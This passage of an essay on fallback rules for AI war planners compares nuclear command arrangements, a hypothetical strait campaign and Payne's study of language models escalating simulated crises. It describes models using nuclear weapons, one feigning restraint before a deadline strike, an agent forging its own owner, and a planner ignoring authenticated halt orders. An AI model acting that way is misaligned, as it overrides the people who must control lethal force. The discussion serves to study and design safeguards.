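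A shorter period reduces that risk, but it also stops more units that have only lost their radio for a while. Suppose half of all broken links work again after an hour, half of the rest after another hour, and so on. If the cabinet renewed the authority just before the link broke, the trade-off looks like this:

| Period of authority | Longest time a unit could ignore a ceasefire | Share of outages that outlast the authority |
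|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 12.5% |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 1.6% |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 0.02% |

The cabinet could set different time limits for different powers, for example letting the authority to bomb lapse after an hour and the authority to shoot down incoming missiles last a month. Blycha and colleagues similarly narrow an agent's permitted actions instead of shutting it down completely when that would cause serious losses.

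Their design can also require a commander and a legal officer to each approve certain attacks separately. The planner can't carry out those attacks without reaching both of them, however good its reasons seem. This requirement would make sense for any attack that could widen the war.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the written limits can still leave out something important. They give the example of an online business that stays within its spending limit and deals only with approved customers, but misleads them about prices. Likewise, limits that allow attacks on power stations in a certain region until six o'clock would allow the strike on the twelfth night, because they do not mention ceasefire offers. The proposal is still a design, which its developers plan to test in simulations. They have left its use in lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

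### False, suppressed and induced deaths

Unlike an expiry time, a rule that transfers authority when a leader dies requires evidence of the death, which gives people a reason to tamper with that evidence. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this through a design fiction, an invented document from the future meant to reveal problems early. The invented document is a technical standard dated 2035 for AI agents that earn money on blockchains, which are computer networks built so that nobody can shut down the programs on them. These agents keep trading after their owners die.

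The fictional standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not, other people vote on who gets it. Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard, using language models to help play both attacker and defender.

The simplest attack is to falsely report a death. Criminals forge death certificates or bribe witnesses, and the registry gives a living woman's agents to someone else. In a war, an enemy could falsely report a leader's death to put an AI planner into its fallback mode. The enemy would benefit if that mode only allowed the planner to defend.

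Attackers can also suppress a report of an owner's real death, so that the agents keep working for whoever holds the owner's keys. If a prime minister died, advisers who had her codes could likewise hide her death from an AI war planner so that it kept working for them.

The most serious attack on a rule triggered by someone's death is to kill that person. Hu and Fangting observe that a contract which transfers valuable agents when a particular person dies creates an incentive to kill them. If an AI war planner is limited to defense once the cabinet is dead, the enemy has the same incentive to kill the cabinet's members, because their deaths would end the bombing.

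In the fiction, the registry's designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses to confirm each death. Some invented numbers show how far this helps. Suppose a prime minister has five official witnesses, and an enemy has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one. If an attack really kills her, each witness has a 70 percent chance of being able to report it. Assuming that the witnesses' fates are independent, the results are:

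| Witnesses who must agree | Chance that a false report succeeds | Chance that a real death gets confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring three of the five looks like a reasonable compromise. But if all five work in the same building as the prime minister, one missile could kill or cut off all of them, so they should be in different cities.

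The designers also add a waiting period in which a person declared dead can prove she is alive. This should work well against thieves who want somebody's trading agents. It would work less well in a war, because an enemy who forges a report of the prime minister's death will probably also jam communications from her bunker, so that her objection never reaches the planner.

In the last attack, an agent invents its own owner. It buys identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names the imaginary person as its heir, so that in effect it inherits itself with its paperwork in order. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between checks and forgery never ends, because each stricter check makes a verified human identity more valuable to fake. A government is in a better position than their registry because it knows its leaders' possible successors before a war and can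 enroll them in person, so its planner would never have to accept a stranger on the strength of documents.

### Language models as wartime leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time. Each announced its intended action and then chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

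The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time in response to nuclear threats and attacks.

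Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it in one of those cases. GPT-5.2 reached it the other two times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The rule represented accidents and unauthorized acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation each time, and once described its plan as "strictly limited to military targets". A planner that stops just short of all-out war can therefore still end up in one if there is an accident or unauthorized act.

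These results fit earlier work. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the change.

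This matters for fallbacks because a shutdown timer or an expiring credential gives the planner an exact deadline for acting. A planner that is losing the war in hour 70 of a 72-hour authorization might gamble as GPT-5.2 did. Designers could make this less likely by ending the most destructive powers first and by not scoring the planner on the state of the war when its authority expires. They should also test the planner with and without a deadline, because a model may show restraint in one condition but not the other.

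The models in Payne's games had nobody above them, like a planner that has lost its government. But they started out as leaders, with no earlier orders to remember and no cabinet that might come back. The games therefore show how these models used supreme authority they had been given, but not whether a planner would take that authority for itself when its cabinet stopped answering.

The games may also have encouraged escalation. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and victory conditions. Every game had a winner, and the briefings gave leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable". A model that refuses to make concessions may just be trying to win. Without people playing the same games, it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. Newer models have also been released since, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6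 Sol in July.

Even so, the lack of concessions in Payne's games is a bad sign for any fallback that relies on a model's judgment. A planner without leaders has no authority to accept a ceasefire for the state, but it can hold its fire while an offer is open. The models in those games sometimes reduced violence, so restraint may be easier to get from them than concessions.

A more direct test would give a model a cabinet that answers its questions for fifty turns and then stops. In some runs the cabinet would be dead, in some a cable would have failed, and in others an enemy would have faked news of the cabinet's death, but the testers would not tell the model which had happened. Later, a lawful successor would make contact and order a halt just as the campaign was about to succeed. The testers could see what the model had done during the silence and whether it obeyed the order to halt.

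## One scenario under each of the rules

A neighboring state has closed a strait with mines and shore-based missiles, and an AI planner is directing a missile and air campaign to reopen it. Neither country has nuclear weapons. The cabinet has approved four more attacks. Missiles are to hit the batteries overlooking the strait at hour 3 and the enemy's naval headquarters, in a port city, at hour 12. At hour 24 bombers are to hit an oil terminal, and at hour 31 they are to hit a railway bridge used to transport ammunition.

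At hour 0 an enemy missile kills the prime minister and all but two of the ministers. At hour 6 the enemy offers a ceasefire. At hour 10 the interior minister announces that he is in charge and wants to accept. At hour 14 the army's top general makes a rival claim and orders the campaign to continue. At hour 30 the finance minister, who ranks above the interior minister and was abroad when the missile hit, contacts the planner and says she wants to stop the campaign. She has a code issued to her before the war, and two judges in different cities vouch for her.

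### The rules side by side

Five of the rules come from arrangements states have made. The sixth combines a shutdown timer like OpenAI's with a list of holding tasks.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What it authorizes | Expiry | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance permission (Eisenhower) | A major attack, with no time or no way to ask the president | A senior commander, who may hold fire | Nuclear weapons against the attacker | When the commander can reach the president or a stand-in | Possible for bombers, impossible for missiles |
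| Sealed letter (Britain) | Silence from the government, confirmed by long checks | The prime minister beforehand, or the captain if the letter says so | Whatever the letter says | A change of prime minister, though a boat at sea keeps the old letter | No public provision |
| Automatic retaliation (North Korea, Perimeter) | Danger to the command system, or in Perimeter explosions and lost contact | Leaders beforehand, though officers may have some say | A nuclear strike | None published | None published |
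| Succession (United States) | The president's death or inability to serve | The lawful successor | Anything the president could order | When the president recovers or someone with a better claim takes over | The successor can cancel earlier orders |
| General instructions (Iran) | Loss of live orders from the capital | Regional commanders | Conventional attacks within the instructions | None known | A halt order, which largely failed in March 2026 |
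| Timer with holding tasks | Nobody renews the authority to attack | Leaders beforehand | Defense and the other listed tasks | A set time for attacks, none for defense | Any lawful authority with the codes |

### Thirty hours

Suppose the cabinet had signed a permission like Eisenhower's, adapted to conventional weapons, that lets the planner attack military targets if the enemy strikes the capital and the cabinet can't answer. The planner spends three hours trying every communications link and then destroys the batteries. The permission still stands after the ceasefire offer at hour 6, but the planner doesn't have to attack again. If the planner's only measure of success is reopening the strait, it destroys the naval headquarters at hour 12. If it also weighs the chance that the dead cabinet would have accepted the offer, it may hold fire. It probably leaves the oil terminal alone either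 way, because the terminal is not clearly a military target.

In the text that Burr published, the authority ends when it is possible to reach the president or another "person empowered to act in his stead". That wording does not resolve the interior minister's claim. The planner can reach the minister at hour 10 and the general at hour 14, but it cannot determine whether either is empowered, and therefore whether its own authority has ended.

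It also matters which officials are unreachable. A clause in the instructions for Strategic Air Command, published by the Office of the Historian, applied when an attack had occurred and it was impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top officers. In this scenario the general staff can still be reached, so a permission worded that way would never take effect. The February 1957 draft had a more useful provision. As Wellerstein notes, it required a commander who used nuclear weapons to report it to the president immediately. If the planner did the same after each attack, its reports would at first go to dead ministers, but the finance minister would have a full record at hour 30.

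Now suppose the planner has a sealed letter instead, and must stop attacking while it checks whether the government is gone. It cancels the attack at hour 3 and finishes its checks at hour 8. The prime minister wrote the letter two years ago, before anyone closed the strait, and ordered a strike on the defense ministry of whichever state is responsible. The planner carries out the strike two hours after that state offered a ceasefire. With no further instructions, it refuses both claimants and waits. If the prime minister had ordered it not to retaliate, the defense ministry would still be standing at hour 30, and the finance minister would inherit a war without that strike.

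Automatic retaliation leaves her the least to decide. Suppose the planner has an attack plan fixed in advance, like North Korea's, that covers the batteries, the naval headquarters and every air base within range. The planner launches everything within minutes of hour 0. The enemy may then never make its offer. Neither of the two people claiming to be in charge can call the missiles back, and the plan doesn't cover how to run the rest of the war.

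Under succession, the planner starts no new attacks, keeps defending the country's ships and ports, and looks for the next person in line. It forwards the ceasefire offer to everyone on the list. At hour 10 the interior minister can prove who he is but not that the finance minister is dead, so the planner does not accept him. It does not accept the general either, who is not on the list. If the law let the first reachable minister act until someone more senior appeared, the planner would obey the interior minister from hour 10 and the finance minister from hour 30.

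Under general instructions like Iran's, twelve copies of the planner each control a stretch of the front. They have a target list and orders to keep attacking until the capital tells them to stop. They destroy the batteries, the naval headquarters and the oil terminal on schedule, because nothing in their instructions covers a ceasefire offer or a minister without a code. When the finance minister orders a halt, ten copies receive the order, but the other two keep firing because the enemy is jamming them.

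The timer allows the first attack but none of the later ones. Two hours before the missile hit, the cabinet renewed the planner's attack authority for six hours, so the planner can still destroy the batteries at hour 3. That authority expires at hour 4, and the planner switches to shooting down incoming missiles, clearing mines and repairing its radio links. Neither claimant has the codes to renew the authority. Because the attacks have already paused by hour 30, the finance minister only has to turn that pause into a ceasefire.

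Each "yes" in this table is an attack that she cannot undo:

| Rule | Batteries | Naval headquarters | Oil terminal | Other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | Yes | Planner's choice | Probably not | None |
| Letter ordering retaliation | No | No | No | Yes, the defense ministry |
| Automatic retaliation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the air bases |
| Succession | No | No | No | None |
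| General instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | More after hour 30, by two copies |
| Timer with holding tasks | Yes | No | No | None |

Any bombers already flying to the railway bridge at hour 30 can turn back if the order reaches them. But holding fire can also do permanent harm. Under succession the batteries survive, and if they sink two tankers before hour 30, the finance minister can't undo the crews' deaths.

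None of the rules is neutral between the two claimants either. The interior minister wants to stop and the general wants to continue, so a planner that stops by default gives the minister most of what he wants without his having to prove his claim. One that continues by default does the same for the general, who may also appear to command forces that are only following their old instructions. The cabinet's choice of default therefore influences a future struggle for power, even if the cabinet doesn't intend it to.

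### Hiroo Onoda and the order that never expired

The two copies that missed the halt will eventually receive a message that the war is over, and they will have to decide whether to believe it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, faced that decision for nearly 29 years. *Onoda of the Jungle* (Langbart, 2023) recounts that the army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang late in the Second World War with orders not to surrender under any circumstances. He held out there until March 1974.

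Onoda's orders gave him good reason to distrust news of peace. According to h2g2's *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda*, a reader-written summary of his memoir, a superior had told him the army would come back for him: "It may take three years, it may take five". In the autumn of 1945 he saw a leaflet with a genuine surrender order from his general. It cited a "Direct Imperial Order", a term he had never heard, so he decided it was a forgery. One of his three companions surrendered and returned with a search party and loudspeakers, but the appeals sounded to Onoda like clumsy translations into Japanese.

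He had also trained for this kind of deception. *Au nom du Japon* (Onoda, 1974), the French edition of his memoir, describes a school for secret warfare that taught officers to let the enemy capture them so they could pass on false information. Before he left, he told his mother not to worry too much if the army reported him dead, because it might not be true.

A leaflet should have changed his mind very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he thought there was a 20 percent chance that the war was over. Suppose also that he had a 95 percent chance of finding a leaflet saying so if it was over, and an 80 percent chance if it was not, because the Americans had good reason to forge one. Finding the leaflet should then raise his estimate only to about 23 percent. A hundred more leaflets would hardly raise it further, since the Americans could have forged those too.

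A visit from Onoda's own commander would be much harder to fake. If the chance of such a visit was 50 percent when the war was over and 1 percent when it was not, the visit would raise his estimate that the war was over from 20 to about 93 percent. When Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveler, found him in February 1974, Onoda said he would stop only on orders from his superior. The government located his commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who by then was selling books, and flew him to Lubang.

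Onoda approached the meeting place at dusk, when there was enough light to recognize a face but he still had a chance of escape. He recognized Taniguchi's voice coming from the tent and waited for him to come out in uniform. Taniguchi read an order ending all military activity. Even then, Onoda expected him to lean over and whisper the real orders, because Suzuki was listening. He believed the war was over only when Taniguchi folded up the paper and said nothing more.

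Software can fake a face and a voice, so a planner could not rely on them to confirm who was giving an order. It would need codes held by several people in different places. Japan was lucky that Taniguchi was still alive, because Onoda's immediate superior, a general, was dead and nobody had arranged for someone else to release Onoda.

A planner may also disregard a recall even after verifying who sent it. Onoda accepted that the voices of his brother and sister, calling from a helicopter, were real, but thought they were taking part in a Japanese intelligence operation. A planner could similarly accept the finance minister's code and conclude that she was speaking under duress or misleading the enemy. Its designers should decide in advance that it must obey any authenticated order to stop. If they want a signal for duress, they need to agree on it with the ministers beforehand, because a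 planner that looks for hidden meanings could find a reason to disregard any order. Taniguchi's order also required soldiers to report to the nearest senior officer, or to American or Philippine forces if they could not find one. A recall for a planner should likewise specify who takes over its forces.

As the years passed, Onoda's distrust became less reasonable. He believed that Japan would never surrender while a single Japanese person was alive, so he read newspapers from a busy, peaceful Japan as proof that the war was still going on. When he learned that Taniguchi sold books, he took it for a cover story. He was in effect giving surrender a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Designers should make sure a planner never becomes that certain its war is still on.

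Onoda may also have known more than he admitted. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote the memoir, later wrote that Onoda's explanation was "full of contradictions", according to Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, a fundraising page for an English edition of Tsuda's book. Tsuda's son claims that Onoda told him he had known the war was over. Onoda also admitted looting a transistor radio in 1965. If he knew, the missing recall was an excuse to keep fighting. A planner rewarded for continuing its campaign would have an incentive to use the same excuse, and could ask for one more proof each time somebody told it to stop. Its designers should fix the standard of proof before the war and take it out of the planner's control.

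Onoda's orders had no expiry date, and people on Lubang suffered for it. HistoryNet describes a series of killings of islanders that began in the 1950s. Emelio Viaña, a farmer, bled to death in front of his sons in 1961 after a Japanese soldier shot him over his lunch. His great-niece Mia Stewart is making a documentary about Onoda and has collected at least six death certificates, based on police reports, for people she says Onoda killed. If his orders had lapsed after the five years his superior mentioned, they would have ended in late 1949 without anyone having to convince him of anything. He might have ignored the date, but he could no longer have said he was under orders.

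### Where the nuclear cases mislead

Eisenhower's commanders, the British captains and the officers in Perimeter's bunker were all preparing for a single decision to retaliate, after which there would be little left to decide. The planner in the scenario makes a long series of smaller decisions. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, it would strike more than 400 targets in 30 hours. It can attack one and wait before attacking the next, or postpone an attack by an hour to see whether a minister calls. For most of its targets, waiting has some disadvantage but leaves the planner free to attack later, so silence from the leaders doesn't force it to choose between retaliating and giving up, as it seems to in the nuclear cases.

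Nuclear command equipment reflects that single decision. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the United States had command rockets very similar to Perimeter's. Such rockets are useful for starting a nuclear attack when other links have failed. A planner's forces also need two-way links, because a successor will want to know what they have done, what they are about to do and whether they have received her order to stop.

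The planner can also defend without escalating. Shooting down a missile heading for a port probably kills nobody and leaves the ceasefire offer intact. Among the nuclear arrangements, only Eisenhower's authorization for air defense came close to this. That authorization is a better model for a planner's fallback than the broader permission that followed, although shooting down a drone with a conventional missile is far safer than exploding a nuclear warhead over one's own country.

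Nuclear and conventional fallback rules also have different purposes. A nuclear fallback is meant to deter the attack that would trigger it, so a government may accept a terrible plan in the hope of never using it. A conventional fallback also has to work after deterrence has failed, as Iran's had to for weeks after Khamenei's death. A planner's designers should therefore care more about how the fallback behaves as the fighting continues than about how frightening it sounds beforehand.

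The nuclear cases make the problem look easier than it is, because everyone involved knows that launching a nuclear weapon is a momentous act, and a captain or his crew may balk at it. A conventional campaign has no single decision that grave. The planner could order 400 attacks that are each within its authority and cause modest damage, but together wreck the enemy's economy and end any chance of a ceasefire. A rule that applies to each attack separately would not prevent this, so the cabinet would also need to limit the total, for example to 20 attacks during loss of contact.

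It can also be hard to tell defense from attack. Suppose that at hour 18, while the ceasefire offer is still open, the planner detects a mobile launcher on the enemy's coast that appears to be preparing to fire at a tanker. If the planner waits, the tanker's escorts have an 80 percent chance of shooting the missile down. If it destroys the launcher first, the tanker is safe, but the planner has bombed enemy territory before the offer expired, and the crew may only have been moving its equipment. The cabinet has to decide beforehand whether the planner may hit a launcher before it fires and, if not, how much extra risk the ships should bear.
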